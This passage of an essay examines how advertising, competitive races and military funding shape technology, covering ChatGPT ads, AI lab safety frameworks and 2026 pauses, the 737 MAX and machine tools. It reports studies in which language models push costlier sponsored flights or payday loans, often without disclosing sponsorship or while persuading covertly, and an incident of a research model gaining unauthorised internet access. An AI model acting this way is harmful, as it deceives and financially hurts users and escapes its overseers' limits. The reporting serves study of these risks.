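The problem persisted after Twitter became X. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August 2026, found that X's feed on average amplifies engaging content that conflicts with many users' own values, especially those of Democrats. The suspected cause, which has not been tested causally, is a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to and the ranking system treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts. Neither study isolates the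 effect of advertising, since a feed funded by subscriptions might also use engagement to guess what people like. But a company that relied on subscriptions would have less reason to mind if people argued less and spent less time on the feed.

### Ads come to ChatGPT

Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said at Harvard in 2024 that he hated ads, that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling", and that they would be a last resort for OpenAI. His reason was that ads set the company's incentives against the user's. At the time, he planned for subscriptions from people who could afford them to support a free version for everyone else.

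By the end of 2025 that plan looked expensive. OpenAI projected that it would need about $200 billion of revenue in 2030 to make a profit, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing. The "code red" of December delayed work on advertising for a few weeks. OpenAI announced on 16 January that ads were coming, and on 9 February it started showing them to logged-in American adults on the free plan and Go, the cheapest subscription at $8 a month. More expensive plans stayed free of ads.

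OpenAI published principles along with the ads, the most important being that ads do not influence the answers. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ads are labelled and appear separately from the answer, and that advertisers receive total views and clicks but no conversations. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows it, to past chats. It said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Free users can refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. The January announcement also promised that OpenAI would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would put users' trust ahead of revenue. This promise addresses the mechanism that operated at Facebook.

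In March the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said users rarely dismissed the ads. In August it said its measures of trust had remained strong. It gave no numbers either time and did not explain how it measures trust. Even with numbers, trust would be a poor measure of whether users are being influenced, because they don't lose trust over influence they don't notice.

The advertising business grew quickly. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), its revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers to date and 89 countries, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

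Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the New York Times that the safeguards would weaken over time. According to Communicate's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*, she argues that companies often start with strict rules, but pressure for revenue gradually leads them to loosen them as they grow. She had Facebook in mind. OpenAI's managers answer that they rank user trust first, then value to the user, then value to the advertiser, and revenue last.

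Some boundaries have moved in the direction she expected. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported in May that American advertisers could also reach people who were not logged in. PPC Land notes that at launch advertisers paid $60 for every thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000. By August OpenAI charged for most campaigns by the click or by results, and it relied on tools that report what people do on an advertiser's own website after they leave ChatGPT. Tubefilter had reported in January that the company would not track purchases. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that in October OpenAI began testing ads that appear while the user waits for ChatGPT to process a request. None of this breaks the rule about answers, but a company that earns money when users buy something has more to gain from breaking it than one that earns the same amount whatever they do.

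OpenAI's advertising revenue also has plenty of room to grow. A billion dollars a year from about a billion weekly users is about a dollar per user, while Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 came to nearly $50 for each daily user of its apps. To close even part of that gap, OpenAI would have to show more ads or make them more effective.

Outside measurements so far mostly support OpenAI on the main point. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by a company that sells search marketing software, found that ChatGPT's answer did not cite the advertiser as a source in 96% of cases. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* puts the citation rate at 3.63% in ChatGPT and 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*, a marketing agency's study of its own sample of 3,697 ads, similarly found that the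 advertiser appeared in the answer about 5% of the time. If OpenAI were crudely selling places in its answers, advertisers would appear in them much more often.

SE Ranking's results are less favorable to OpenAI on another principle. The company put health off limits to ads in February, but SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts it tried, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Its healthcare category may include questions that OpenAI does not consider sensitive, such as those about vitamins or gym equipment, but more than a quarter is still a lot.

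### The company that refused

Anthropic took the opposite course in the same month, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that its assistant would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. The piece compares Claude to a notebook or a clean chalkboard, and argues that when someone asks about running shoes or mortgage rates, Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". The company left room to change the policy, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

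Two companies with similar products, competing in the same market, thus made opposite choices within days. If competitive pressure determined both choices, the obvious explanation is that the companies faced different pressures. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support, so not showing ads costs it less, and it can use the absence of ads in its marketing. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic's commitment will be temporary. Conviction may also have played a part, but how much would be clear only if keeping the promise became expensive.

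Even without ads, a company has incentives other than helpfulness. Anthropic needs people to renew their subscriptions, and the last section showed how far a company without advertisers can go wrong by giving users what they like.

### Models that serve a sponsor

OpenAI's ads appear outside the answer, but businesses that build their own assistants on a company's model can tell it what to promote. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond to such instructions. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel site that earns commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between one costing $500 to $700 and a comparable sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500.

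Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newest, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Even when the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. The models did not invent facts about either flight, but when they mentioned the sponsored one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average.

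To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β* × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + *γ* × commission rate × sponsored fare.

Here *α* is the model's general inclination to recommend the sponsor, *β* its sensitivity to what the flight costs the user, and *γ* its sensitivity to what the company earns. Most models had a high *α* and a clearly positive *β*, while *γ* was erratic and often close to zero. So the models were following the prompt's hint to favour the sponsor, though somewhat less when the cost to the user was high, rather than maximising the site's income.

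In the last test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, while all the other models shown did so at least 60% of the time.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were following instructions, as we generally want them to, and that the cheapest flight is not always the best. It also points out that the study contains no evidence about what ChatGPT or its competitors do to their own users. These points are right, but the models reacted very differently to the same hint, so their developers had built in different limits on what a paying business can make an assistant do to its user. This supports premise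 2, that builders decide, though the result was seldom good for the user.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models named a payday lender to the struggling user in all 200 trials. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% in the open models and to zero in the OpenAI models. This defence is easy to use, but a person has to suspect something before asking, and a table of flights doesn't help somebody who has been offered a bad loan and sees nothing to compare it with.

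*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that few people suspect promotion. In the study, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. One in five books were randomly designated as sponsored, so a person who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The second column of figures shows what share of the books people named as promoted were in fact sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

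| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

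The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect on its own, as did putting sponsored books first. People's choices changed when sponsors influenced what the chatbot said, and labels did little to counter this. OpenAI's policy of keeping sponsors out of its chatbot's answers is therefore sensible, and changing it would matter a great deal.

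The stakes in the experiment were low. Sponsored books were no worse than the others, and people talked into one were about as likely as anyone else to keep it when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers told them what had happened, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. A persuasive chatbot is fairly harmless when it sells good books, but not when it sells loans.

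Ordinary product testing might not reveal the difference. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies and tested it with 179 people. They had trouble spotting the ads and preferred replies with hidden ads to replies without any. The hidden ads would have won an A/B test that measured satisfaction, just as the flattering version of GPT-4o won one.

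### What the free user gets

A strong defence of advertising is that somebody has to pay, and many users can't or won't. In the Stanford survey described earlier, half of American adults would have given up chatbots for a month for $11.40 or less, so a $20 subscription makes no sense for them. In most of the world, $20 buys much more than in the United States. Forrester polled 409 people who use AI to answer questions, and only 6% said they would move to a paid plan if ads appeared, while 83% said they would stay on the free one. OpenAI argues that ads let it offer these people better models and higher limits than it otherwise could.

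Even an assistant that slightly favored its sponsors might be worth having. Someone who gets $10 of benefit from a free assistant each month and loses $1 to bad recommendations is still $9 better off than with no assistant. People who could not have afforded a concert ticket accepted the same tradeoff with commercial radio, and most of them were glad to have it.

But OpenAI promises both free access and independent answers, so the bargain it describes doesn't require the user to lose the dollar. The access argument justifies showing ads, but it would justify changing the answers only if separate ads brought in too little to pay for the service, and no one outside the company can tell whether that is the case. The averages also don't show who would lose. The conflict of interest falls on people who can't pay for an assistant without ads, and they are also the people most likely to ask about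 a payday loan.

A poll about accepting ads cannot settle the matter either, because respondents were thinking of visible ads. And when a product becomes normal at school or work, some people will keep using it on terms they dislike, as students did with TikTok.

### How to tell if the answers are drifting

Counts of how often an advertiser appears in answers are hard to interpret, because a good answer about hotels may mention Booking.com whether or not Booking.com has bought an ad. Comparing the free and paid versions of ChatGPT would be more informative, if both used the same model and were asked the same questions thousands of times. If the free version recommended advertisers more often, or criticised them less, something other than helpfulness would be affecting the answers.

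The spread of ads from country to country offers another test. Suppose answers mention a brand 10% of the time before ads arrive in some countries and 13% afterwards, while the figure rises from 10% to 11% in countries still without ads. The one-point rise common to both groups probably reflects a new model or the brand's own popularity. The other two points would need another explanation. The most useful brands to watch are those that buy the most ads, such as the grocery service Hungryroot, which accounted for about 80% of the food and drink ads in SE Ranking's sample.

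Both tests look for favours to particular companies, but an assistant could also drift towards recommending purchases in general. A person with a dripping tap, for example, can change a washer for pennies, call a plumber or buy a new tap. An assistant that increasingly suggested buying something would help advertisers as a group without favouring any one of them. If OpenAI trained a single model for the free and paid versions, both would give the same answer. Researchers could look for this drift by asking each new version the same household questions and counting how many answers recommend a purchase.

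Advertising can also get into an assistant's answers without OpenAI selling it. Assistants increasingly rely on outside tools, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures services that place advertisements in the results those tools return, where the model reads them but the user may never see them. Even complete separation between OpenAI's advertising department and its models would not keep these advertisements out.

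EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a system that chooses ads separately from the one that writes replies, which rules out direct interference while an answer is being written, but not slower influence. If ad clicks ever became part of the reward used in training, or if a manager choosing between two candidate models could see which brought in more ad revenue, the answers could shift toward what earns ad revenue even if the two systems stayed separate. The best evidence is inside the company, and an outside auditor could check for both by reading the list of reward signals and the reports from A/B tests.

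## Races between rivals

An auditor could find out what an AI company chose, but would have more trouble telling whether it could have chosen differently without losing to its rivals. Premise 2, that builders decide which values go into a technology, offers little comfort if careful builders lose to careless ones. The firms in Dewatripont and Tirole's analysis compete for customers repeatedly, so a scrupulous firm usually loses some sales but stays in business. In a race, the team that finishes first takes most of the prize, so a cautious team can lose everything it was competing for.

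### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

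Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much capability counts compared with skimping on safety. When *μ* is small, even a weak team can win by doing so.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won some of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams therefore keep cutting until *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

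*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning and its AI works 80% of the time, so its prospects are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one team drops to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to about 0.595 and its prospects to about 0.42. The other team has the same incentive to cut safety. That incentive disappears once both teams reach 0.5, where each team's prospects are 0.25 and would get worse if it alone raised or lowered its safety level. The risk of disaster is then 50%. If both teams chose complete safety, each team's prospects would be 0.50, twice as good.

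All the teams in this example want to avoid a disaster, as we would expect from premise 1, and each is free to choose its own safety level. They still end up with about an even chance of disaster.

More teams make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. More surprisingly, so does better information. With *μ* and *e* still at 1, the risks of disaster are:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
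|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

When the teams know everything, the most capable team always wins, and in this example its safety level equals its lead over the second team. A team that leads by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.3, because a runner-up that dropped every precaution would only tie with it. A team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

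When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and the main danger is that all of them are weak. Adding teams makes that less likely, so it can make the race safer if capability matters enough. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. In other cases, Armstrong and colleagues favour teams merging and building trust with one another. In the first example, halving the enmity to 0.5 removes the risk.

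With a slight change, the model also shows how a team can benefit from being careful if its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues look for the point at which no team wants to change its safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose instead that one of two teams commits to complete safety first, and the other believes it. The second team no longer has to worry about being undercut, so its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, with which it wins two races in three. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and the careful team's chance of winning without a disaster rises from 25% to 33%. But if the rival ignores the commitment and stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight and the risk of disaster is still 44%.

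This model applies to AI companies only to the extent that they are in such a race. Coming second in the chatbot market has not yet ruined any company, and precautions do not always slow a company down, since customers also want an assistant that doesn't delete their files. The model fits better if one company could gain a permanent lead. AI companies do resemble teams with full information, because they publish test scores and outsiders rank their systems within days.

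Enmity is the hardest number to estimate. Few people would say that a competitor's success is as bad as a catastrophe, but a company can have a respectable reason for wanting to win. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley suggests how Anthropic's managers may think. If they expect things to go well 80% of the time when they are in front and 60% of the time when somebody else is, stopping alone looks like a mistake. But every company can believe this about itself. If two companies do, at least one of them is wrong, and they will race as hard as two companies that cared only about money.

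### The reactor that was ready first

Rivals in a race can also settle on a design for reasons that have little to do with the people who will live with it. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The US Navy developed this design in the early 1950s because it was compact enough for a submarine. The economist Robin Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water came to dominate civilian power largely because of the Navy's early choice.

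National prestige connected the two. In December 1953 President Eisenhower promised the United Nations that the United States would share peaceful nuclear technology. The following year the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid, and in 1956 Britain opened a much larger station at Calder Hall. American officials wanted a civilian plant of their own quickly, and a light-water reactor was the kind they could build soonest. The Navy's reactor group adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began producing power at the end of 1957. The United States then helped European countries buy light-water reactors and supplied the enriched uranium to run them.

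Cowan explains the rest by increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as people use it. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a better type would cost 90, and each type gets 10% cheaper whenever the number built doubles. After eight light-water plants, the next one costs about 73. Each utility that wants a single power station will sensibly choose light water over the better type, so the better type never gets built, even though building eight would have brought its cost down to about 66.

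In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to NEI Magazine. Britain and France spent fifteen years trying to make gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores the world's standard, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. France sold the last one to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered the design. By the end of 1975, Canada's heavy-water reactor was the only remaining competitor to light-water reactors.

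It is unclear whether this was lock-in, at least if lock-in means that the world got stuck with the worse reactor. Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior", but nobody has built the alternatives in comparable numbers, so the comparison rests on what engineers expected of them. The alternatives that utilities did build often disappointed. Britain started work on an advanced gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. The safety comparison is also mixed. A compact light-water core overheats quickly if its cooling fails, while a big graphite core warms up slowly, but graphite can burn, as it did at Windscale in 1957.

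The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raise a more general objection to claims of lock-in. They count a bad outcome as a market failure only if somebody could have known better at the time and had a workable way of doing better. If the gas-cooled reactor had been far superior, its makers could have sold the first few at a loss and made the money back later. General Electric and Westinghouse did sell early light-water plants at fixed prices, and lost a great deal of money on them. A maker would have needed even more money to do the same for a design that started further behind, though Britain and France had state resources.

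Canada is the best evidence that the race did not determine every country's choice of reactor. Its engineers wanted a reactor that ran on natural uranium, because the country had no enrichment plants, and they kept to heavy water while most of the world bought American reactors. The pressure to be first therefore explains why light water was ahead in 1957 much better than it explains why each country later bought it. The history of light water also shows how a priority can outlast the reason for it. Submarines needed a small reactor, and American officials in a hurry had little time to ask whether the same design was also best for towns, which needed a cheap and safe one.

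### Boeing against Airbus

Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX could read its builders' emails. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the aircraft for eighteen months. Its final report, published in September 2020, starts its account with the competition between Boeing and Airbus.

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular short-haul jet with new engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus, along with 100 copies of a 737 with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing's board approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, the next month.

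The 737 sits low on the ground, so the new engines were too large to hang where the old ones had. Engineers mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. They corrected this with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

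Airlines did not want to put pilots who already flew the 737 through simulator training, which is expensive and takes them off the schedule. Boeing made avoiding this training a goal of the programme. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft, or $150 million on its first order of 150, if regulators required simulator training. The committee found that in 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might mean more certification and training. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful.

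Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise and counter a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash.

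Competition worked here much as premise 3 describes, except that it rewarded Boeing for serving its customers. The airlines that bought the aircraft wanted low fuel and training costs, and they got both. The pilots needed to know about MCAS, and the passengers needed them to know. Neither group could tell that anything was missing, so MCAS was a hidden quality.

Some of the builders did want more caution. An engineer had pressed for a system that cross-checks airspeed and sensor readings, and said that managers rejected it because of its cost and its possible effect on training. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned about exhausted workers and asked the head of the programme to stop production, but it continued. He wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". He is a clear example of premise 1, since he knew that he shared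 the passengers' needs.

Competition with Airbus only partly explains Boeing's decisions. It explains why Boeing put new engines on an old design, why it hurried and why it feared simulator training, but it explains less well why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a military tanker that used two sensors, and the MAX carried two as well, so comparing them would have needed little extra equipment. Boeing's repair made MCAS compare them, and the aircraft continued to compete with the A320neo. The committee also blamed a culture of concealment at Boeing and an arrangement under which Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's checking. Airbus faced the same competition without a comparable disaster, although it was lucky that the A320 stands higher and had room for bigger engines.

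Boeing lost far more than it saved by spending less on safety. The 737 MAX's grounding lasted twenty months in the United States and cost the company more than $20 billion. A manager who had foreseen that cost would have paid for simulators. But the penalty came too late to guide anyone's decision, and it depended on two crashes whose cause investigators could trace.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

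AI companies have written competition into their safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a few dangerous capabilities and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI will release it, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

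OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

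The last condition makes the clause less dangerous than the race model, in which teams undercut one another, because OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards above those of the rival that prompted the change. But the minimum then depends on the least careful company with a powerful AI system. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 0.9 on some scale and a rival released a system at 0.3, OpenAI could in principle go down to 0.35 and keep this part of its promise.

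The third condition is sound for some dangers but doubtful for others. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk, because attackers would otherwise use the first. But each system can separately escape its developer's control. If each of five systems has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is nearly 5%, so a company that lowers its standards because others have done so still adds risk.

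Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. By late 2024, a footnote in the policy made an exception similar to OpenAI's. The third version, from February 2026, went further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it put some of the strictest measures among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now promised to delay development if it was both leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

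OpenAI's exception depends on how careful its rivals are, while Anthropic has tied its promise to how far behind its rivals are. Anthropic's promise is close to the race model with full information, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. It is realistic in requiring caution when the company has the least to lose by it, but it leaves the company to judge whether it is ahead. If two companies are about level and each thinks the other is ahead, neither has to delay.

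A company that promises to match a rival's cuts in safety could discourage the rival from making them. Similarly, when a shop promises to match any competitor's price, its competitors have less reason to cut theirs, because they won't gain customers by it. For such a conditional promise to work, the response has to be quick and certain. OpenAI has said only that it "may" adjust, after an investigation, which could give a rival months of advantage. An unconditional commitment, like the one in the modified race model, would do more to reassure a rival, but would leave the company worse off if the rival took advantage of it.

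Employees seem to doubt that any AI company will slow down first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people who worked at leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They know this pressure firsthand, though it is also convenient for them to believe that only governments can make their companies stop.

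### The slowdowns of 2026

Within weeks, OpenAI slowed down on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggesting that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company took time to strengthen its safeguards, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals.

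In September, Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that pause it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed its persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

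OpenAI had declared a Code Orange over growth a year earlier, and customers pay for persistence. If competitive pressure alone determined OpenAI's decisions, it should have released the model. Still, the pauses were short and followed incidents that had alarmed its staff, the public and the White House. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training can free capacity for customers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for that reason.

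Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. In September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down, warning that a commercial "race to the bottom" made the dangers worse. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents this as time to improve security and alignment. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and agreed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier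 model in its own capabilities research.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay with the models they already have. He thinks the 14-day wait would do more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay in the arrival of superintelligence, but they used the same group's model,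 so their estimate is not really independent.

A delay that sets the world back two or three days probably takes away little of Anthropic's lead, so it is weak evidence that companies can withstand large sacrifices. The extra security may still be worthwhile, since the theft of a model can't be undone. Moving a hundred specialists could well be a larger sacrifice than the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have paused anyway, a possibility nobody outside the company can rule out.

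Amodei's larger claim is that competition can push companies toward safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is also competitive pressure, because companies are competing for a small number of researchers who are very hard to replace. Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in being believed. His account is plausible for practices that job candidates can see from outside, such as publishing a risk report, but less plausible for the quality of the work behind the report.

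He adds that the method works best for the company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leader does gain if every company keeps its present position. But in the race model, the leader also has the most room to take precautions, so the timing is consistent with sincerity as well as self-interest.

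People who think American restraint is pointless usually cite competition from Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and would have less advanced models to copy or steal. If they are right, a leader loses less by waiting than in the race model, where each team's capability is independent of the others'.

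Accepting lower test scores would count against the strict theory of competitive pressure more than a short delay does, because developers compete on those scores. Suppose a company that lets anyone download its models left material about cyberattacks out of their training and accepted lower scores on hacking tests. The company couldn't monitor misuse or withdraw access after release, so leaving out this material would be one of the few lasting precautions, although a determined user might train the knowledge back in.

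Even then, the company might be worried about regulators, or about business customers who would be uneasy with a hacking tool. Its choice would be the strongest evidence against the strict theory if its rivals kept the material in and customers preferred the higher scores.

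## Military and state demand

An army may want an AI model that is good at hacking, though the same skill may make a bank uneasy. When an army is the customer, soldiers use the product, a ministry pays for it, and the people it affects include the enemy. Premise 5, that what serves users does not harm others, fails for weapons. But armies also buy trucks, radios and computers, and civilians often end up using what an army paid engineers to invent. Under premise 3, that competition rewards builders who meet users' needs, suppliers have a reason to satisfy the army but not to consider the civilians who use their inventions later.

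A state has unusual influence over a technology when it pays for the design before anyone else would buy it. Suppose 1,000 small workshops would each gain $30,000 from a simple automatic machine, after paying for its construction. If the design costs $40 million, no manufacturer will pay for it, because the workshops' gains total only $30 million. An air force then pays $60 million for the design of a complicated machine that makes aircraft parts. Manufacturers don't have to recover that cost, so they sell the complicated machine to any large firm that can use it. The small workshops get nothing until the cost of designing the simple machine falls below $30 million. If the air force had needed the simple machine instead, taxpayers would have paid for the design and the workshops would have got their machine.

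### Machine tools

In the 1940s, a skilled machinist usually guided a machine tool's cutter to shape metal parts, working from a drawing or a template. The US Air Force wanted faster aircraft, but their curved wing panels were slow and difficult to cut this way. In 1949 it gave a contract to John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who proposed to guide the cutter with calculated positions. Parsons hired engineers at MIT, who took over the project and demonstrated a working machine in 1952. With their method, numerical control, a programmer describes the part in numbers and motors move the cutter to match.

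General Electric and other companies had meanwhile built a rival system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part while the machine recorded his movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them to make copies.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that record-playback lost to numerical control for reasons that had little to do with cost. He wrote that the Air Force wanted complex parts, managers wanted to depend less on machinists, and engineers preferred mathematics to craft skill. An engineer who had worked on both systems told him that record-playback left the machinist in charge of the machine, while numerical control put management in charge. By Noble's count, the military spent at least $62 million developing and spreading numerical control between 1949 and 1959. The Air Force also put more than a hundred of the machines into its contractors'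 factories when few firms would have paid for them.

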